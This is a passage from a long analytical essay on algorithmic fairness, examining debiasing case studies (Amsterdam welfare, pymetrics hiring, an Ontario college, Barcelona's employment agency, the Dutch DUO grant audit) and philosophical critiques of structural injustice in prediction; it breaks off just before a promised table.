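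Lighthouse Reports could not settle the question from outside. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. It also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The caseworkers took over again, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to a process with known biases was also a decision.

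### Hiring models that looked fair in total

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers four years of results from hundreds of models, compared with a few months from one model in Amsterdam. The records come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers, and run from December 2018 to December 2022. They include about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had no power to edit or veto the research.

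Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The label was therefore whether someone already worked there, so the model could learn patterns that past discrimination had left in the workforce. Pymetrics aimed to debias every model before use. A pymetrics-funded study of seven models confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

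On average, the models recommended 58 per cent of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read those the model had not recommended.

Overall, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90 per cent of the white rate, well above the 80 per cent threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics itself had earlier reported similar figures.

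But the US guidance applies to each job separately, and totals can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 42 per cent of the Black applicants and 60 per cent of the white applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The model for the second recommends 55 and 50 per cent. Together they recommend 48.5 per cent of Black applicants and 55 per cent of white applicants, so the combined ratio is 0.88, which hides the disparity in the first job.

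Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position that had enough applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact where a group fell below the four-fifths line and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6 per cent) showed adverse impact. After a correction for the false alarms expected when testing hundreds of positions, 82 (10.62 per cent) remained. The corresponding figure was 5.32 per cent for Asian applicants and below 1 per cent for Hispanic and white applicants.

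The positions with adverse impact received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 per cent of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. Many of these applications still received a recommendation. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended, about 7 per cent of all those that Black applicants submitted.

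Missing data make the estimates uncertain. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They expect their count to be too low, partly because positions with few self-reports dropped out of the analysis. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race performed differently in the games from those who did not.

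The study also does not explain why the gaps appeared. One plausible explanation is that a constraint applied in training equalises selection rates among the people in the test data, but later applicants for a particular job may be a different mix. However, Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance, so they could not say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

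The study also does not show that the employers would have done better without pymetrics. Its closest comparison is an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of jobs. But the experiment compared applicants with equivalent CVs, whereas the pymetrics figures compare everyone who applied.

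Debiasing each model separately also left a problem that appears only across employers, which is that the same applicant can be rejected for every position. A model can contribute to this even if it selects every racial group at equal rates. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed to apply for 25 positions before their risk of total rejection fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

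### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Pymetrics built its own models and could constrain them during training, but many public bodies buy a finished model and can only adjust its output. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a college in that position could achieve.

The Ontario college uses a system it bought to predict which new students will not finish their programme on time, so that advisers can contact them early. The researchers could not test that system, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records. The replica predicts success or failure from 46 facts available at enrolment. The researchers then applied six published corrections to its output, separately for age, gender and residency, and measured the results on 42,138 records they held back.

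The model can make two kinds of error. If it predicts success for a student who later drops out, no adviser contacts that student. If it flags a student who would have finished anyway, that student takes an adviser's time and may feel singled out. The table shows both errors for domestic and international students.

| Correction | Domestic non-finishers missed | Domestic finishers flagged | International non-finishers missed | International finishers flagged |
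|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 7.9% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| One new threshold for everyone | 49.9% | 5.2% | 56.4% | 1.9% |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 43.8% | 7.9% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| Changing uncertain predictions by group | 38.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| Changing predictions with high bias scores | 43.8% | 7.9% | 55.1% | 2.2% |
| Changing predictions with a substitute model | 43.8% | 7.9% | 77.3% | 1.0% |
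| Group thresholds that flag about half of each group | 16.4% | 37.1% | 8.7% | 50.0% |

The substitute model did the most harm to international students who were going to drop out. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of non-finishers it missed rose from 56 to 77 per cent. The software had labelled international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group, and then gave them more predictions of success. They already received more of these than domestic students, so the gap between the groups widened.

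The correction for uncertain predictions had the same fault. When the researchers set it to favour the group with fewer predictions of success, the gap between the groups fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the model missed 49.9 per cent of domestic non-finishers instead of 43.8 per cent. With the same setting, the substitute model changed nothing.

McConvey and colleagues describe these two corrections as favouring a group that was already advantaged. Whether they did depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag mainly brings stigma, international students benefited from having fewer, but if it brings useful help, those who needed it were worse off, however favourable their group's statistics looked.

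The clearest harm came from a correction for gender that changed predictions with high bias scores. By predicting success for nearly everyone, it cut the gap between the model's rates of correctly identifying successful women and successful men from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. The model then missed 84 per cent of the women who did not finish, up from 56, and 73 per cent of the men, up from 41. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where a measure on a dashboard improves but students' chances of getting help do not.

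Group thresholds came closest to statistical parity and identified far more of the students who would drop out. But they flagged about half of all students, and the college could realistically contact only 8 to 25 per cent. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to see about 100 students in the first weeks of term. If the college could pay for that, group thresholds might do more good than any other correction in the table.

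Students whose gender the college recorded as unknown gained little from any of the corrections. The test data included only 42 of them, too few to fit a separate model. The original model wrongly flagged a third of those who went on to finish, but that was only about 6 of 18 people.

These results come from a stress test on old records, and no adviser acted on them. McConvey and colleagues cannot confirm that their replica makes the same predictions as the college's system. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and adapted some of them heavily. Treating the smaller group as the disadvantaged one is therefore a fault in their implementations and need not affect every use of the techniques. A college could have avoided it by checking its own figures first. The label is also crude, because it counts transferring to another institution as failure. The hospital that had used costs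 as a stand-in for illness could switch to a better label, but a college that buys a finished model usually cannot.

### Equal totals at an employment agency

An audit of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, which has not tested any debiasing, shows how a change in outcomes could be mistaken for a successful correction. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at the agency, Barcelona Activa, between September 2017 and September 2022. The agency's staff search a commercial platform for candidates, choose a shortlist and send it to the employer.

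Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. As with pymetrics, breaking down the totals showed larger gaps. For full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0 per cent of women and 11.9 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs the rates were almost equal. In jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 the ratio was 0.79, and in jobs paying less there was no gap. The minimum salary of women's matches was also €1,147 lower on average, and it was lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

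Over those five years the gap between men's and women's overall shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points, although the agency had no documented programme to reduce it. Shortlisting rates for everyone also fell, from about 18 to about 9 per cent, which would shrink the percentage-point gap even if the ratio between the groups stayed the same. If the agency had installed a debiasing tool in 2018, someone simply comparing the gap before and after would have attributed the whole improvement to the tool.

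The audit cannot separate the influence of the platform, the staff and the candidates. The vendor did not disclose how its search ranks people, staff kept no record of the terms they searched for, and the data contain nothing about skills or experience. Almost a quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender. The data include no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The agency may exclude them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

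### Structural inequality and the remaining gaps

None of the four cases tests whether technical fixes can overcome structural inequality, although critics of debiasing sometimes cite results like these as proof that they cannot. A test would require a correction that kept the statistics equal in use, and then evidence that people's lives remained unequal because of conditions outside the model. In Amsterdam and at many of pymetrics' clients, the statistics did not stay equal in use. The Ontario corrections were never used on students, and Barcelona made no corrections.

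The pattern of errors in Amsterdam also doesn't fit the structural explanation well. If lasting disadvantage had made the correction fail, the extra errors would probably have fallen mainly on migrants, but in the pilot they fell more heavily on Dutch nationals. In the other cases, the records don't show whether the cause was structural inequality, a poor label or a badly chosen input. For instance, international students in Ontario may finish more often because the college selects them differently, and women in Barcelona may have had different experience from the men they competed with.

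The cases support a narrower criticism of how organisations use debiasing. Amsterdam relied on a test with one year's applicants, and pymetrics' totals covered hundreds of jobs. In both cases, the gaps became visible only when someone checked live decisions in enough detail. Such checks can show that a correction has failed, and sometimes how to repair it. But they stop at the flag, recommendation or shortlist, before anyone has received a benefit, job or degree.

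## Why equal predictions can leave inequality in place

Suppose a correction works. The labels are true, the chosen statistic stays equal across groups in daily use, and nobody who runs the system is prejudiced. Critics argue that one group can still end up worse off, because the inequality comes from conditions that the model does not change.

### Inequality without a biased decision

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of such conditions in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She defined structural injustice as social processes putting large categories of people "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" and so keeping them from developing and using their abilities. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) applies her definition to algorithms. Young's main example was Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat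 because a developer is converting the building. She finds nothing affordable near her job, spends her savings on a car to get to work, and then cannot pay the deposit on a new flat. She may become homeless even though nobody she deals with has broken a rule.

A biased decision is simpler than structural inequality because it has a decision-maker and a right answer. If a loan officer refuses a creditworthy applicant because of her race, the bank can overturn the refusal. Structural inequality can persist even when each decision looks defensible by itself. In 2016, Amazon chose which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, citing cost and efficiency. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses an investigation that found a wide racial gap in coverage. The share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share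 among white residents. Narayanan suspects that Amazon's data reflected segregation, unequal incomes and shopping patterns.

The lender in the earlier redlining example is in a similar position. Its records correctly show more missed payments in the second group, whose families have less money because of redlining. If it refuses loans to that group more often, it makes no factual mistake, so any objection has to be moral.

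### Compounding an earlier injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that people have a reason to avoid any action that would compound an earlier injustice. An action does this if the decision-maker takes the injustice, or one of its direct effects, as the reason for acting, and the action deepens or entrenches the harm. For example, a life insurer might charge a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die during the policy term. The price would accurately reflect her risk, but it would add a financial loss to the harm the abuse had already done.

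Hellman gives the example of Darnell, a loan applicant who earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. His lender knows that judging people by income disadvantages Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. Hellman points out that discrimination may have affected all three. Low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination harms health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Using these predictors may therefore compound the injustice as much as using income did.

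Better data would not help Darnell, since everything in his file is true. Hellman's principle gives the lender a reason to approve him, but other reasons can outweigh it, and she accepts that it may make a difference only to applicants just below the cutoff. If only one firm acts on the principle, it may also lose customers to its competitors. She therefore suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary to protect abuse victims, and notes that many US states have one. The lender needs only a good reason to believe that injustice caused a particular correlation, not proof, although the principle carries less weight when the evidence is weaker.

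In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate decisions can be objectionable but worries more about their future effects than their history. When jobs, wealth and status follow race, employers learn to treat race as a sign of ability. People who expect this have less reason to invest in skills, which makes the employers' belief look correct. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then spread each person's setbacks to others. Eidelson would want to break this pattern even if it had arisen innocently, and even if an employer could identify the best candidates without error.

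The two views differ over people whose misfortune is not part of a wider pattern. If a swindler ruins one applicant, Hellman's principle gives a lender some reason to go easier on him, while Eidelson's argument gives none. The two may agree about loans that are likely to fail. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria to reach more Black borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If they end up worse off than they would have been without the loan, his argument favours the stricter criteria, even though those leave a wider racial gap in lending. Hellman could say the same, because refusing someone a ruinous loan does not deepen the harm they have suffered. Both arguments therefore depend on how a loan affects the borrower.

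### Whether evidence would hold in a just world

Loi and colleagues propose a narrower test. They consider whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a world much like this one but without the relevant injustice. Applying it takes four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
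3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it.
4. Judge whether the connection would survive.

If it would not, they think that organisations should be more cautious about using the evidence to punish people or restrict them.

Loi and colleagues developed the test by comparing two ways of directing police patrols. One system forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage and sends officers to the scene. Both may send more patrols to the same minority neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues argue that the forecast works largely because redlining, segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty, and crime with it, in certain places. Without that history, the records would be a poor guide to future crime. The forecast therefore fails the test, while the camera system passes because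 cameras would show who was at the scene in any society. Some forecasts also pass. Past thefts at a busy station would predict future ones even without that history, because pickpockets go where the crowds are.

They argue that the difference would remain even if the two systems had equal error rates. A city could raise the evidence required to send a patrol based on a forecast until both systems had the same false positive rate, and the forecast would still seem less fair. This argument relies on an intuition that a reader who cares only about how often police stop innocent people may not share.

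Loi and colleagues also argue that Hellman's principle cannot be used to distinguish the two systems, because both increase policing of people already harmed by injustice. Hellman could reply that her principle supplies only a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and that a violent crime in progress is a much stronger reason to send officers than a forecast is.

In lending, they think a postcode would probably fail, since it predicts repayment by reflecting segregation and unequal access to wealth. Savings are a harder case. Suppose the lender approves only families with enough money to keep paying after a job loss, and that 800 of the 1,000 families in its first group have enough, compared with 400 of the 1,000 in the second. Savings pass because they would help people keep up their payments in a just society too. Loi and colleagues reason the same way about a scarce drug that works less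 well in people with diabetes. A doctor may take the diabetes into account even if injustice made it more common in some communities.

A lender could replace postcodes with savings, pass the counterfactual test, and still turn away three times as many people from one group as from another. Someone whose main concern is the inequality itself will find the test too permissive. Hellman's principle would still count against these refusals if low savings are a direct effect of redlining.

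It can also be hard to apply, because nobody can observe the just world. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, as with any judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Such confidence is easy to reach about a camera but much harder about a criminal record, which may reflect a person's temperament, their circumstances and how closely police were watching.

### The case for accurate prediction

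Defenders of accurate prediction can agree that the world is unjust but deny that distorting predictions will improve it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that people who pose the same risk should generally get the same decision, and that equalising selection or error rates across groups often prevents this. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for marginalised people and can leave every group worse off.

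Suppose a screening test is unpleasant and worth having only for people above a certain risk of disease. Of 1,000 people in each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B are above that risk. A clinic that screens 50 people from each group will miss ten in group A who need the test and give it to ten in group B who do not, so both groups are worse off. This holds only if the risk estimates are right. If doctors had under-recorded the disease in group B, those ten extra tests might be worthwhile.

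This defence leaves more room for redistribution than critics sometimes suppose. In a 2018 paper that Eidelson quotes, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors advised decision-makers who care about the make-up of the selected group to keep the most accurate predictor and change how they use it, for instance by setting different thresholds. A lender can have an accurate estimate of a loan's risk and still choose to make the loan. Defenders object to distorting the estimate, because the lender would then not know how much its generosity cost or whether it helped.

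The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in her 2019 article *Bias In, Bias Out* that unequal predictions stem from inequality in the world. If Black people have been arrested more often than white people, any method that predicts arrests from the past will forecast the same difference, whether a judge or a program uses it. Adjusting the program can hide the difference, and abandoning the program returns the task to judges, whose forecasts are harder to see. Mayson wanted courts to reconsider how they respond to risk and to offer support where possible, which brings her close to some of the critics.

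*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that a well-regulated algorithm can guard against both open and unconscious prejudice, and that investigators can examine it in ways they cannot examine a human mind. St George's supports the second point, because Franglen's written rules helped the Commission prove its case. Some evidence for the first comes from a separate study, quoted by Narayanan, in which Kleinberg and other co-authors simulated bail decisions. With an algorithm's predictions, courts could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Racial disparities would have fallen at the same time.

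Real courts do not always follow the simulation. Research that Narayanan cites found that when Kentucky introduced risk assessment, it benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the tool was more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Kentucky illustrates the critics' third premise, because the unequal result came from how the courts responded to the scores, and recalibrating the tool would not have changed which areas had the more lenient judges.

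### What a loan does to the borrower

Most fairness measures stop at the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed it one step further by modelling what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. In their main simulation, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

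75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. Banks usually set a higher threshold. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when p is above 80 per cent. Loans to people between the two thresholds cost the bank money but help the borrowers on average. Below two thirds, both sides can expect to lose.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75 per cent chance and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, and one unit of profit is what it earns from one repaid loan.

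| Loans made to the group | Average change in the group's credit scores | Bank's expected profit from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | +14.3 | 5 |
| 60 | +6.8 | −25 |
| 80 | −0.8 | −55 |

Suppose a bank that cares only about profit would make 20 loans to a small, disadvantaged group, although 40 would be better for the group. The bank also wants to lend to 80 per cent of a much larger group, but it must lend to both groups at the same rate. It would lose more money by cutting loans to the larger group than by making bad loans to the smaller one, so it will choose a rate close to 80 per cent for both, and the disadvantaged group's average credit score will fall.

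Liu and colleagues found this effect in the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. Equal lending rates lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers when a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case. But Liu and colleagues also prove that in some populations equal opportunity leads a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, and that neither rule is always better.

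The result also depends on whether the bank's estimates are right. If the 60 people rated at 50 per cent would really repay 75 per cent of the time, making 80 loans would raise the group's average by about 22 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that when a bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, fairness constraints are more likely to help that group.

The model covers only one round of lending. It assumes that scores rise by 75 points or fall by 150, and that being refused a loan has no effect on anyone's score. A credit score is also a poor indicator of whether a family got to buy a house. Liu and colleagues expect wider economic changes to matter more than lending policy over long periods. Their work still refutes the assumption that a constraint meant to protect a group must benefit it.

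They suggest that the bank choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's expected scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the table, that means making 40 loans if the bank will accept a loss of five units. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, later built a training method that accounts for long-term effects. The developer sets a limit on the probability that the method will return a model that is unfair in this sense. Other methods, which *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys, estimate the delayed effect from later data and use it as a reward in training. These methods make "debiasing" harder to define, since they show that a technical method can also aim to improve people's later circumstances. But the developer needs to know what happened to people after earlier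 decisions, and a lender's better forecasts still do not add to any family's savings.

### Who gains and who loses

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that even perfect prediction can leave inequality in place. Most fairness measures, they note, accept the decision-maker's goal and compare people who are equally useful for reaching it. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired only for profit would therefore be fair by definition. They object that these measures treat inequality as legitimate if it is based on "merit", ignore inequality outside the decision, and overlook inequality within groups.

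One example has, in effect, four applicants, two from a well-off group and two from a poorer one. Each pair has one productive and one unproductive member. Without the job, the well-off applicants have one unit of income and the poorer ones have none. The job adds one unit. A subsidy leads the employer to hire both poorer applicants and the productive well-off one.

| | With the subsidy | Without it |
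|---|---|---|
| Incomes in the poorer group | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Incomes in the well-off group | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Productive share of those hired from the poorer group | 50% | 100% |
| Productive share of those hired from the well-off group | 100% | 100% |

Predictive parity requires the last two rows of the table to match. Ending the subsidy makes them match, but it leaves one poor applicant with nothing and makes nobody in the table richer.

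Kasy and Abebe then used the COMPAS data to estimate how different risk scores would affect time in jail. In one scenario, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one point. In another, they gave the maximum score to everyone later recorded as reoffending and the minimum to everyone else.

| | Adjusted by race | Original scores | Perfect prediction |
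|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk Black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Higher-risk white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Difference in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, while the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles. Kasy and Abebe conclude that fairness and equality can conflict. Their figures support this, with two qualifications. First, the whole increase in the racial gap comes from removing the adjustment. Moving from the original scores to perfect prediction narrows the gap by half a day, though it lengthens the average stay across all defendants from 44 to 57 days and makes stays much more unequal overall. Second, about two thirds of the adjustment's reduction in the gap comes from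 keeping white defendants in jail 7.4 days longer, while Black defendants spend only 3.9 fewer days there. A reformer who wants Black defendants to spend less time in jail would therefore have reason to look for a better approach.

The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the risk score was as good as randomly assigned. Kasy and Abebe call this assumption strong. If judges knew things the data left out, the estimated effects on jail time could be wrong.

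Their second proposal is to work out whose interests a system already serves. Suppose a training programme costs £100 a place, admits someone who would gain £50 and rejects someone who would gain £200. Those choices make sense only if the organisation values a pound to the first person at more than £2 and a pound to the second at less than 50p. Kasy and Abebe treat such implied weights as a measure of social power. They connect this to who owns the data and who chooses the model's objective, which comparing error rates cannot reveal.

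### Remedies outside the model

Critics who accept these arguments propose four main kinds of remedy. The first is to change what a prediction is used for, an idea central to what some scholars call substantive fairness. These scholars look beyond the single decision to the social conditions behind a difference in risk, and ask whether the decision has to turn that difference into further disadvantage. A clinic might find that poor patients with unstable housing do badly on a drug because they miss appointments. It could refuse them the drug, or it could pay for transport and give them a caseworker.

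Loi and colleagues, who give this example, think their test works in reverse here. If a high risk exists only because of injustice, that is an extra reason to use the prediction to help. A city could use the same crime records that make a weak case for more stops to plan better street lighting. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show which use is more defensible but not how well it works. A risk score may also be the wrong tool for choosing whom to help. Narayanan compares a student who is struggling academically with one who plans to leave and start a company. Both are likely to drop out, but tutoring would help only the first. An organisation needs to estimate the effect of its help, ideally from a trial, as well as the risk.

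Algorithmic reparation, which Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021, goes further. They want designers to start from how race, sex and class combine to disadvantage people, to build systems that actively undo past harm, and to remove systems that cannot do this. Their case is theoretical. The race-adjusted scores in Kasy and Abebe's simulation crudely resemble the idea, and they halved the gap in jail time, largely by jailing white defendants for longer. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a loan is a risky form of reparation because failing to repay it lowers the recipient's credit score, whereas a grant could not. Reparation by race also faces legal limits.

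Public investment would act on the causes directly. In the redlining example, 20 borrowers in the first group and 60 in the second missed payments because they lost their jobs and had no family money. If a public fund had made their payments until they found work, neither group would have missed any. An accurate model trained on the new records would then rate the groups equally without debiasing. The example leaves out the cost of the fund and any effect it might have on how people borrow or look for work.

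Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by choosing them more accurately. Suppose an agency has £100,000 and each place on its programme costs £1,000. If it uses a simple rule, it can offer 100 places, half of them to people in serious need. If it spends £20,000 on a model that raises that share to 60 per cent, it can afford only 80 places and will reach 48 people in serious need instead of 50. If the model raised the share to 70 per cent, the agency would reach 56 and the model would be worth buying. Politics may matter more than this arithmetic. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, and he thinks researchers who want more of it should try to persuade the public instead of building it into a definition of fairness.

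The last remedy is not to use a model, and the case for this is good when the predictions are worthless. Narayanan wrote in August 2025 that, as far as he knew, no vendor of automated hiring tools had let independent auditors test whether its products predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, found that adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face made the same video score much higher. Equalising such scores between groups would only distribute arbitrary results more evenly. Poorer applicants would still bear most of the burden, because employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs. A fairness measure of a single employer's model would not detect this.

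A model can also predict fairly well without justifying the decisions based on it. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone before trial. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed that much risk. Other surveys might give different answers, but if this one is roughly right, courts should release most of the people they detain because of risk scores, even if the scores have equal error rates across groups.

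Some critics add that a debiased model makes a bad institution look respectable and so delays deeper reform. Narayanan calls fairness fixes "a bandage for a bandage", but he admits that this claim is hard to test. Whether withdrawing a model helps also depends on what replaces it. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, welfare applicants went back to caseworkers who had shown biases of their own. Replacing an unreliable hiring game with a lottery among qualified applicants could leave applicants no worse off, but they might lose out if the employer went back to a manager who preferred people like himself.

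## What auditors need to know about society and history

Deciding whether to repair a model, withdraw it or leave it alone requires knowing whom it harms. Critics argue that finding this out takes more than statistical skill, because an auditor makes five choices before calculating anything: which groups to compare, which population to compare them within, which recorded outcome to treat as the truth, which unit to examine (such as one score or a whole procedure) and what counts as harm. An audit in the Netherlands shows how much each choice can change the result.

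### The DUO risk profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to look for students who had only pretended to move out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out its rules. It was a fixed formula and involved no machine learning:

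risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

Younger students and those who lived close to their parents got more points. The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education. The adjustment depended on registration records, and it is zero in the examples below.

| Student | Points | Education factor | Score | Risk category |
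|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lower vocational, 500 metres from parents | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | Very high |
| Aged 23, lower vocational, 3 km from parents | 55 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Aged 23, university, 3 km from parents | 55 | 0.8 | 44 | Medium |
| Aged 22, university, 60 km from parents | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | Very low |

Employees then went through the students in order of score and manually chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit. The regulatory news service DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the risk factors were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification.

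DUO kept no record of students' origins. The problem became widely known in 2023, when journalists surveyed more than 80 lawyers. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that 97 per cent of the accused students in those cases came from migrant backgrounds. That figure covered only students with a lawyer. The consultancy PwC then tried migration statistics by postcode, but the results were inconclusive. DUO later sent data on more than 300,000 students to Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where people and their parents were born. Statistics Netherlands returned only group totals, which the foundation Algorithm Audit analysed for DUO.

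Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) shows that 22 per cent of the 248,650 people receiving the grant in February 2014 had a non-European background, meaning they or a parent was born outside Europe. The profile rated these students high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, mainly because more of them were in lower vocational education and lived near their parents. Employees then selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. The government switched to random checks, apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

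### Five choices that change the result

Algorithm Audit's groups depended on where students and their parents were born, so a student whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch. This matters if employees reacted to surnames, and there is reason to think they did. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC found signs from as early as 2010 that employees mainly visited vocational students with a "non-Dutch-sounding last name". Suppose a tenth of the students counted as Dutch have migrant grandparents, and employees visit 3 per cent of both these students and the non-European group, but 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The rate for all students counted as Dutch will then be 0.75 per cent, and the non-European group's rate will be measured as 4 times as high instead of 6.

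An auditor can also overlook a group, as Amsterdam did with parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. An auditor who worked only from the list in the Dutch equal treatment act might not have checked for discrimination by socio-economic status. Weerts (2026) notes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that the act does not list level of education, although the constitution and human rights treaties can protect characteristics outside the list.

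Auditors need some knowledge of policy to choose a comparison population. Of the 410 students whom DUO visited and cleared in 2019, 59 per cent had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit compares this with the group's 22 per cent share of grant recipients in 2014, which gives a ratio of 2.7. In 2015 the government stopped the grant for new students in higher education, so most recipients in 2019 were in vocational education, and nearly half of those had a non-European background. Vocational students with a non-European background alone made up about 35 per cent of all recipients in 2019, which lowers the ratio to 1.7 at most.

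The risk profile was only one step in the process, so an auditor who examined it alone would have reported a ratio of 2 and missed the larger disparity that came afterwards. Even among students whom the profile had rated high risk, employees were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice in individual employees and suggests that their instructions may have contributed. For instance, employees did not visit student houses but treated living with relatives as a reason for a visit. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), a student who lives with a brother or an aunt is entitled to the grant. An auditor needs to know which students live in student houses and which live with relatives to see why such instructions could favour one group. Pooling results can also hide disparities, as the totals at pymetrics hid gaps in particular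 jobs.

The apparent size of the disparity also depends on which harm is measured. Weerts argues that a fraud check is itself a disadvantage, whether or not a penalty follows. The table uses the 2014 figures.

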